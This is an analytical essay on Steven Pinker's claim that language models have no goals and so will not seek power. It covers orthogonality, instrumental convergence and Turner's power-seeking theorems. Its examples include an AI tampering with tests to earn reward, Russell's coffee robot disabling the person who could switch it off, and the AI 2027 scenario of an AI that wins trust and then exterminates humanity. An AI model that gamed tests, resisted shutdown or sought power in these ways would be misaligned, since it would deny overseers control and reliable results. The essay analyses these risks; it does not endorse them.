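# Pinker's objection that language models have no goals and so cannot seek power

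## What Pinker has said about intelligence, goals and domination

Steven Pinker is an experimental psychologist at Harvard and the author of popular books on language, the mind and human progress, including *How the Mind Works* (1997), *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and *Rationality* (2021). For more than a decade he has argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, he remarked that the chatbot writes plausible prose "without overt goals". Together, these claims support the objection that a text-predicting program has no goals and so will not seek power.

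The worry is that AI systems might gain control over money, computers, institutions and finally people, and that people could not take that control back. Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including staying switched on. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, even when circumstances change.

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write text itself. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network learns from an enormous quantity of human writing. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which makes outputs more likely when people, a grader model or an automatic test score them highly. An agent is a language model that a program, called scaffolding, runs in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a task and tools, carries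 out its commands and returns the results. Pinker made his 2023 remark about a chatbot that answered questions, and agents are a big reason people still argue about it.

### Before ChatGPT

Pinker wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. The essay starts from the computational theory of mind, which treats beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". A machine could therefore have motives in principle, but Pinker argues that wanting and thinking are separate mechanisms: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and writes that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself".

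Pinker thinks people expect intelligent robots to overthrow their masters because the intelligent animal they know best, the human, was shaped by natural selection for rivalry. He says AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and he attributes the desires of despots and serial killers to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He adds that few of the people who predict these dystopias imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anybody.

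Only part of that answer depends on motives. Pinker also held that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", and that engineers would build in safeguards with the same common sense that goes into table saws and space heaters. He dismissed the idea that a system might try to disable the safeguards by asking, "Why would it want to?" He also considered the worry that a system could be so good at one of its programmed goals, such as commandeering energy, that it tramples on others, such as human safety. He replied that there would be plenty of time for testing and repair. The point about alpha males would not have answered this worry, since a system can trample on people without any urge to rule them.

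Pinker separated two fears about AI in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay he wrote after *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that the fear that machines will set out to enslave people rests on "a confusion of intelligence with motivation". In human brains, he wrote, "reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", which he considered an accident of our competitive evolutionary history. He answered the fear that machines will harm people by accident, while pursuing a goal someone gave them, by arguing that any sensible designer builds in many goals at once. He also observed of the AI of the day that "none of these programs has made a move toward taking over the lab". Unlike his other arguments, this is evidence about how particular systems behave, so newer systems can strengthen or weaken it.

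By June 2022 the systems under discussion were language models. Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) contains two texts by Pinker and a reply by Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In it, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". The goal is essential to this definition, because a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to throw the game. He argued that reasoning cannot supply the goal, which "must be exogenously built into a system". Natural selection built several goals into humans, he wrote, including power and status.

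Pinker also told Aaronson that GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, was "unquestionably awesome at its designed-in goal of extrapolating text". But he denied that it had intentions. People use language to express their intentions and to read other people's, he argued, and GPT-3 was "not even set up to input or output intentions". Aaronson hardly responded to this point. The two argued mostly about whether "superintelligence" means anything, and Aaronson offered a simulated Einstein, sped up a thousandfold, as proof that it does. In his closing text, Pinker mentioned the fear that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination" as one of several bad extrapolations from the human case. The dangers he took seriously were mass unemployment, invidious sorting of people by their data, and systems that people exploit to fool other people.

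### What he said in 2023

The phrase about goals comes from a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (February 2023). Pinker was impressed that ChatGPT could produce relevant, well-structured prose "without overt goals, explicitly represented facts", or the other things one might have thought such prose needs. He was explaining how surprising the statistics of half a trillion words are, and he drew no conclusion about safety from this.

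By "overt", Pinker probably meant explicitly represented, in a form that an engineer could find and read, as in an older, symbol-based AI program. Later in the same conversation with the Harvard Gazette, he describes a better kind of search engine which, unlike a language model, would have symbols for people, places and events, and "representations of goals and causal relations". Saying that ChatGPT has no explicitly represented goals is a good deal weaker than saying that it steers towards nothing.

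When the interviewer brought up artificial general intelligence, Pinker called the idea "incoherent", like the idea of a "general machine". He said that people can fantasise about a superintelligence that takes over the universe, or about Superman's X-ray vision, but that this doesn't show either is physically possible. These objections don't depend on whether ChatGPT has goals.

In Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (December 2023), Pinker objected to the unstated assumption that intelligence comes with a desire to dominate. He said that "motivation is independent of calculation" and that a system will pursue the goals people give it, which do not have to include "keeping itself in power or even alive indefinitely".

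In his Quillette interview, Pinker treats AI systems as having goals. He even describes deep learning, the technique behind language models, as "giving a goal to an artificial neural network" and training the network to shrink the gap between that goal and its current state. He objects that the result is opaque, because the network's means of reaching the goal are spread across billions of connection weights. He would prefer hybrid systems whose goals and constraints an engineer can look up and change.

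Pinker often discussed AI in 2023. Harvard Data Science Review's *The Intelligence and Rationality of AI and Humans* (2023), a podcast episode from April, was promoted with the question of whether platforms like ChatGPT would be "running the world anytime soon". An August episode of another podcast, World of DaaS (2023), covered how AI does and does not mirror the brain. The writer Richard Hanania published an email exchange in which he and Pinker discussed, among other topics, whether people wrongly picture intelligence as a single scale running across species and machines. Pinker may have said somewhere in these discussions that language models have no goals and therefore will not take over, but he did not say it to the Gazette or to Quillette. The combined argument is best treated as a reconstruction from two remarks on different subjects.

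### Two arguments

The reconstruction, argument A, runs like this:

1. A system seeks power only if it has goals.
2. Language models have no goals.
3. So language models do not seek power.

Argument B is the one Pinker has actually made since 2015:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not settle what the goal is.
2. Human beings want to dominate because natural selection gave them that goal, and AI systems do not come from natural selection.
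3. So a highly intelligent AI system need not want power.

People easily move from one claim to the other because both imply that the machine will leave everyone alone. But B is the claim that an intelligent system's goal need not be power, which presupposes that the system has a goal. A is the claim that it has none.

The claim that language models have no goals fits badly with Pinker's own definition of intelligence as the ability to attain a goal, which implies that anything intelligent has a goal. He told Quillette that it is "a stretch to deny" that language models are intelligent in some way. It follows that they have a goal, and in 2022 he had said what it was.

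One reply Pinker could make is that the goal belongs to the people who design or use the model, as a tin opener's purpose belongs to the person who wants the tin open. The phrase "designed-in goal" allows this reading, and the reply is adequate for a chatbot that answers a question and stops. It is much weaker for an agent, which works around obstacles to reach the result the user asked for. Once a system does that, whose goal it was originally hardly matters to the question of whether it could seek power.

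Or he could emphasize the word "overt" and claim only that a language model contains no explicit representation of a goal. That is defensible, but it does not establish A's second premise, which requires that language models lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat has no concept of warmth and still holds a room at twenty degrees. It also fits the definition of purpose in Pinker's essay on tech prophecy, which is control "guided by discrepancies between its current state and a goal state".

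B is the better argument, and AI safety researchers accept its first premise, which they call the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. They draw a gloomier conclusion from it than Pinker does, which is that intelligence no more brings kindness with it than a lust for power, so the outcome depends on which goals a system ends up with.

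The "need not" in B means only that a clever machine without ambitions is possible, which leaves open how likely one is. Yet Pinker concluded in 2015 that fears of computers running amok are "a waste of emotional energy". To reach that conclusion, he has to assume two more things. The first is that systems will end up with the goals their designers meant them to have. He mostly takes this as given, since he speaks of goals as things that someone programs or designs in. The second is that power would not be much use for pursuing those goals. If it were, a system could want power as an instrumental goal, that is, purely as a means, without any alpha-male psychology.

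Pinker's remarks on world politics in the Quillette interview suggest how he might defend the assumption about power. "Realist" scholars of international relations such as John Mearsheimer hold that states seek power and expansion because going on the offensive is the only real protection against invasion. Pinker thinks this is wrong about most states most of the time. His examples are Switzerland, which protects itself by being hard to conquer, and the Netherlands, which is not eager to reconquer Indonesia when it can trade. He did not apply this argument to machines, but the realists' claim resembles the claim that nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to want power. He would probably answer the claim about AI in the same way, by pointing to all the agents that get what they want without conquest.

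Good evidence that systems built on language models have goals would refute the claim that language models have no goals (A), but it would not affect the claim that an intelligent system need not want power (B). To weaken B, a critic has to show that systems are likely to acquire a desire for power in training, or that quite ordinary goals make power useful.

### The 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander

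Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On September 20, 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), because he considers formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologised for any inadvertent offence but did not withdraw the claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

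Alexander answered on October 6 with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which takes up four arguments from Pinker's letter. The first concerns intelligence. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment teach it. Alexander replied that his case needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and the expectation that later models will keep improving until they surpass humans. He reminded Pinker of their 2022 debate, in which Pinker had doubted that bigger models would stop making GPT-3's silly mistakes. He also brought up the Gazette interview, in which Pinker had enjoyed ChatGPT's failure to tell whether a woman alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. was alive at noon.

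Alexander is clearly right on that point, since the models stopped making those mistakes within a few years. This does not weaken argument B, because a machine could be better than people at everything and still have no wish to rule them. But it now matters more whether Pinker is right about what machines want, which was not very important while he could say that progress was slow.

Pinker followed up on November 23 with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he traces his scepticism to *Enlightenment Now*. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AI waits until people trust it and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because it finds people "too much of an impediment". Pinker sets this beside Alexander's estimates that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three, and he clearly expects the reader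 to find the combination absurd.

Whether or not the scenario is absurd, Pinker's argument about alpha males does not fit it well. The AI in it has no desire to dominate. It is covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, and people are in the way. The distinction between being smart and wanting something is not enough to answer a scenario like this. Pinker also needs his claim that competent designers give a system many goals, including human welfare.

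The claim that machines want nothing did appear after Pinker's dispute with Alexander, but in another writer's work. Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) is a satire written in Rand's voice. Robbins's Rand accepts Alexander's view that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, but three sentences later she declares that a machine "wants nothing". Although the piece is satire, it shows how easily a writer can assert A when only B has been put forward.

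In the same month Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and his name is first on its list of signatories. The signers say that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and they conclude that it is not a safe AI company. Pinker's signature does not commit him to the view that AI will escape human control, because the statement attributes that warning to Anthropic, and a charge of hypocrisy holds whether or not the warning is sound. The other signatories support this reading, since they include both Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be lethal, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns under the name Beff Jezos for building AI faster. Pinker's signature is in some tension with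 his 2023 remark to Quillette that it is "a fantasy" that a system could improve itself to omnipotence too quickly for anyone to stop it. But the signers' complaint about a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" is aimed at the people who run Anthropic, and Pinker has never doubted that people want power.

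## Whether a system built on a text predictor has goals

Argument A assumes that language models have no goals. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and on the system in question. Developers turn a text predictor into an agent in stages, and each stage changes the answer.

### Three senses of "goal"

A satnav has an explicit goal. It stores the coordinates of a destination and uses them to work out a route, and an engineer could find those coordinates in the device. Pinker seems to have meant goals of this kind when he said that ChatGPT writes without overt goals.

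A system can also have a goal in the sense that the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it wants something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. One of his examples came from a chess programmer, who complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful to anyone playing against the program, although nothing in its code stated such a rule.

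Whether an AI system could have felt desires, such as thirst or longing, depends on whether it could be conscious, which nobody knows how to test.

The worry about AI takeover requires only that a system have goals in the behavioural sense. A chess program can try to capture your queen without feeling anything. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk from AI, predicts that superintelligent AI is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior". This prediction is about what such a system would do, and it could be true even if the system had no inner life.

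If engineers could find an explicit representation of a system's goal, they could check the goal and change it. A system that steers towards an outcome without a goal they can find is harder to correct, so the absence of overt goals is not very reassuring.

Dennett thought that wanting something is nothing more than behaving in a way that the want best explains. Philosophers call this position interpretationism, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* An interpretationist would compare possible wants by how well they explain what a chatbot does. Suppose it declines to finish a racist joke of a kind that appears in full on plenty of web pages. A want to predict the next word explains the refusal poorly, and a want to help without giving offence explains it better. But this applies to the finished chatbot, and the model behaves quite differently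 when it has only been pretrained.

### Pretraining and the case for Pinker

During pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose the text is a thriller in which a robber tells a cashier to open the "till". If the model gave "till" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it gave a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The program adjusts the network's connection weights slightly to lower the loss, then does the same for an enormous number of other tokens.

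This number does not depend on what happens to the cashier or anybody else. The text is also fixed in advance, so the model's prediction cannot affect which word comes next. Pretraining therefore never rewards a model for making the world easier to predict.

A model trained to predict text need not have predicting text as its own goal, because what a training process optimises can differ from what the resulting system steers towards. Pinker made the same point about evolution in *How the Mind Works*. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but people do not generally try to spread their genes. They want food, sex, friends and status, and many of them use contraception. Likewise, the "designed-in goal" that Pinker ascribed to GPT-3 was more its designers' purpose than something GPT-3 would overcome obstacles to achieve.

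Perhaps a pretrained model doesn't steer towards anything in particular, and this is the strongest point for Pinker's side. To predict human writing well, a model has to continue a robber's lines as well as a cashier's, but it doesn't need to share the aims of either. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. Gravity, for example, acts on arsonists and firefighters in the same way, whatever their aims.

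Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot will also say it has thought of an object, but if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot that talks about its ambitions may likewise have no settled ambition.

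This is a good reason to doubt what a chatbot says it wants, but a weaker reason to think the system is harmless. Shanahan and his co-authors recognised that somebody tricked by a chatbot into sending money would not be consoled to learn that it was only playing a swindler. If the character has an aim and the system carries out the character's decisions, the system steers towards that aim for as long as the character lasts. In a purely pretrained model that may not be long, because a few lines of new text can replace the character with another. But developers want the same helpful character to appear every time, and they use further training to get it.

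### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model writes whole answers and something scores them. A common form of the training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × divergence from the earlier model

The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The smaller β is, the further training can move the model from its original behavior to increase reward.

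In an example coding task, a program scores 1 if it passes the automatic tests and 0 otherwise. The best trade-off multiplies the earlier probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.25, a score of 1 multiplies an attempt's probability by about 55 before the rescaling. The table shows the results for an easy task and a hard one, using invented starting probabilities. In both, the model starts with a 1% chance of tampering with the tests so that any program passes.

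| Attempt | Reward | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working program | 1 | 10% | 79% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Tampers with the tests | 1 | 1% | 8% | 1% | 34% |
| Fails | 0 | 89% | 13% | 98.9% | 62% |

Honest success and tampering become more common by the same factor because they earn the same score. On the hard task, where honest success was rare to begin with, tampering ends up ten times as common as a working program. This is reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It requires neither malice nor any idea of cheating. A developer who notices the tampering can score it 0, and training will then make it less common by the same arithmetic. Pinker has this kind of testing and repair in mind, and it works on tampering that somebody notices.

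Training that rewards success also weakens the argument from imitation. Pretraining makes an answer likelier only if it resembles what people wrote, whereas this training makes an answer likelier if it worked. A working program gets the same boost whether it is conventional or unlike anything a human would have written. Over many tasks, this favours generally useful habits, such as checking whether a command succeeded and trying something else if it didn't. A model with those habits steers towards outcomes much more than a pure text predictor does.

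Training a model with reward does not show which outcomes it pursues. We cannot conclude that it wants reward, just as we cannot conclude that a pretrained model wants to predict text. A model that had learned to please the user, one that had learned to pass tests, and one with only a bundle of useful habits might all score the same in training and behave differently later. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 how this can happen, using an agent that played a video game and did not use language. In training, the coin it had to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, because it had learned a goal that nobody had chosen for it.

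Alexander's view that machines can have unintended goals depends on this possibility. Robbins's Rand grants him the point and remarks that men too "generalize wrongly" and "find shortcuts to rewards", which correspond fairly well to the coin and the tampered tests. In his October letter, Alexander makes a related point about abilities. He observes that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those tasks. If training can produce unintended skills, one can't assume that it produces only intended goals. This argument is an analogy, though, and the coin is better evidence.

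Pinker has partly conceded the point. He told Quillette in December 2023 that an AI that pursued one goal at all costs would be "artificially stupid", since intelligence consists of satisfying several goals together. But he added that this is "the kind of stupidity you might have in a single network" trained to achieve a given goal. He was criticizing people who treat deep learning as the definition of intelligence, but today's agents run on deep learning, so the concession applies to them. Stupidity in Pinker's sense is also little reassurance, because such a system could still be very good at achieving its one goal.

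In Pinker's favour, developers train their models towards several goals rather than one, commonly rewarding them for being helpful, honest and harmless, and perhaps brief. That is close to the many goals he says a sensible designer would build in. But developers supply these goals as scores during training, and then have to find out what the network learned from them.

### A goal in the prompt

With scaffolding, a developer can add a goal much more simply, by stating it. For example, a company might give an agent the task "keep this website online" and let it run commands on the server.

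On the first turn, the model receives the task and a list of its tools, and writes a command to load the home page. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result, an error message, to the text. On the second turn, the model reads the task, its own command and the error, and writes a command to inspect the server's records. The records show that the disk is full. On the third turn, the model deletes some old temporary files, restarts the server and loads the page again, and the page appears.

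At each turn the language model continued some text, as it always does. But the whole system restored the website, and if the problem had been an expired security certificate, it would probably have renewed the certificate to get the same result. The system has a goal in the behavioural sense, because it steered towards one outcome by whatever route the circumstances required. The premise that language models have no goals therefore does not extend to agents built from them. The goal is also overt in the way Pinker meant, since anyone can read it in the prompt.

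Having the goal in the prompt rather than in the network makes hardly any difference while the agent is working, because it still works around obstacles. The difference matters more over longer periods, because the goal disappears when the run ends and the next user can give the same model the opposite task. A plan to take over anything would have to outlast a single run, so it would need either an agent that somebody leaves running or an aim that training had put into the network itself. This supports Pinker's objection, although companies have obvious reasons to leave an agent running if its job is to keep a website online.

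A prompt also leaves out a great deal. "Keep this website online" does not specify which files the agent may delete, or what it should do if an administrator wants to take the site down for maintenance. The model fills those gaps with what it learned in training, so even a goal given in a prompt depends on that training.

### Attempts to measure goals

Researchers have tried to find out what language models prefer by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and required each model to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be counted as indifferent.

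They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that ranks the outcomes and accounts for the choices. Their version gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because models do not always answer the same way:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

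A system that picked answers at random would often prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and no ranking could fit those preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed such a cycle, and the ranking predicted a model's choices better as models grew. The researchers also trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, and in larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the ranking itself. This is some evidence that the network represents the utilities explicitly, but it does not show that the network uses the ranking when it acts.

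Some of the preferences were ugly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The results on power were mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, and found that models moderately favoured non-coercive power, with no trend by model size. Most of the larger models were strongly averse to coercive power, which Pinker could cite in support of his objection. The larger models were also averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers point out that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

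It is unclear how much these answers reveal about goals. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined the related practice of using surveys to find out which culture's values a model holds. They asked whether the results stay stable when the survey's design changes and whether answers on a few issues predict answers on others, and they concluded that such surveys have significant limitations. A more basic difficulty is that a model gives up nothing when it chooses between two sentences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. That is far from random, but the ranking still fails to explain many of the answers.

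Two papers examine what models do as well as what they say they prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. All twenty had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks, and the paper suggests that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that the training objectives do not easily explain them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. A single ranking predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The paper then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and found what its subtitle calls "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

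The two findings are compatible. A model may reliably pick one task over another when someone offers it both, yet make no effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, and a goal requires that effort. The forced-choice results therefore show that models have something like preferences, which is more than the premise of argument A allows, but these preferences fall well short of goals.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort directly. They wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is, so they compared its performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

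goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Measurements are noisy, so a goal-directed model should measure each block several times. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17 centimetres and it builds 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over the random average, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. The researchers estimated the height a model's skills would allow by testing each skill on its own.

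Most of the eight models, which dated from early 2025 or before, measured blocks repeatedly when estimating a height was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Models that showed more effort on one task generally showed more on the others, including one in which the tower fell and they had to decide whether to rebuild it.

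This result slightly supports Pinker's objection, and Everitt and colleagues wonder whether language models are "best understood as agents at all". But the models were partly goal-directed, and the premise of argument A is true only if they are not goal-directed at all. The researchers also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the results of their own actions. The experiment tested only goals given in the prompt, so a model that stopped measuring early might have been following a trained preference for finishing quickly.

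Telling those possibilities apart requires looking inside the model as well as at its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to do both. The method changes an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and uses probes to decode what the network represents about those surroundings and about the agent's next several steps. The decoded plan can then be compared with what the agent does. Pinker told Quillette that language models have no representation of facts in the world, "only a statistical composite of words", and probes of this kind test that claim directly. If they can be made to work on large agents, engineers could inspect a network's goals in roughly the way he hoped to inspect those of a symbolic program.

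## Whether having goals leads to seeking power

Argument B starts from the orthogonality thesis, a premise Pinker shares with the people he is arguing against. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that a designed intelligence could just as easily think like the shmoos, Al Capp's comic strip creatures who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the same premise with the paperclip maximiser.

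The dispute is about whether a machine would need power as a means to its goals. It might, even if it had no interest in power itself, just as people with no interest in wealth still need money for rent.

The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with Pinker's assumption that machines will want roughly what their designers intended. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may well want to do that task, rather than have a desire chosen at random from all possible desires.

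### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share a few basic drives. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012, which he called instrumental convergence. As Gallow summarises them, both expect an intelligent agent to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wants. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it still exists, still has that goal, and has more ability and resources to pursue it.

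Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, illustrates the point about survival with a robot sent out for coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". His best-known dispute over this was with the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. Their view was very like Pinker's. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, they wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. LeCun posted the article online and Russell answered in the comments, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

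Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, although nobody gave it any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. This is a good answer for tasks that end, but it doesn't cover tasks that never finish, such as keeping a website online. He also thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. If the safeguards failed, he argued, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one specialised in stopping it.

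Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If, for example, the person would stop the robot 1% of the time, pressing the button that disables the person raises the chance of coffee from 99% to 100%. But if pressing it carries a 2% risk that somebody else stops the robot, the chance falls to 98%, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. Zador is right that Russell's result depends on leaving out such risks. However, Russell meant to show only that a robot can have a reason to disable somebody without any feelings about power, and his example does show that.

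Zador added that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Russell had the stronger argument, because such a robot has taken control away from people even if it never harms them.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who was trying to get the two sides to engage with each other, thought their central disagreement was whether people can make a machine's goals match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not.

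### Counting goals

Alexander Turner, who was then looking for a mathematical treatment of the subject, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that everyone involved should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given their beliefs about the machine's goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

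Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its goal gives each of the four outcomes a value, and the agent always picks the best one available. Nobody knows the goal, so suppose each value is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. With a thousand other outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 1000/1001.

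Turner and colleagues get their result without choosing a distribution. Any four different values, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in only six of them. When they say that "most" goals favour staying on, they mean most of the ways to assign the same values to the outcomes. The theorem extends this counting to much more complicated environments, for agents that maximise their average reward in the very long run. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. Most goals therefore favour dodging the ghosts, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

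Turner and colleagues define power as roughly the best value an agent could obtain from its position, averaged over possible goals. If values run from 0 to 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, and one with a choice of two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3. This definition does not involve other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet understand when seeking power in this sense takes power away from anyone else.

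The figure of 3/4 also depends on treating shutdown like any other outcome. Suppose that the value of shutdown can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, while the other three values still lie between 0 and 1. Half of the time, shutdown is worth more than 1 and is therefore the best outcome. The rest of the time, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be best, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. The overall probability that staying on is best is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and it could never exceed 1/2 however many other outcomes the agent had.

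The theorem still holds here because it counts all four ways of giving one outcome the wider range. If the wider range goes to any of the other three outcomes, staying on is best with probability 7/8. But a designer can deliberately give the wider range to shutdown rather than choosing among the four at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

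It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to trained systems, which are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to a much wider class of decision-makers, those that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a parameter. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". That condition may not hold, because training can produce a goal quite different from the reward. Turner now calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies a system's goal.

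### Many goals and safeguards

Pinker thinks designers will always build AI to serve people's interests. He argues that no sane engineer would make power a system's goal, or build the single-minded kind of system he calls "artificially stupid". In Popular Science he considered an AI that floods a town because its job is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called such scenarios "self-refuting", because they require a machine that is superhumanly brilliant yet makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He wrote that the ability to balance conflicting goals "is intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install.

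This is hard to reconcile with argument B. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, a machine can understand exactly what people want without wanting it too. The dam controller could correctly predict the drownings and still have a goal that gives them no weight. Skill at balancing goals also doesn't determine which goals are being balanced. A competent burglar, for example, intelligently weighs speed against noise and the value of the silver.

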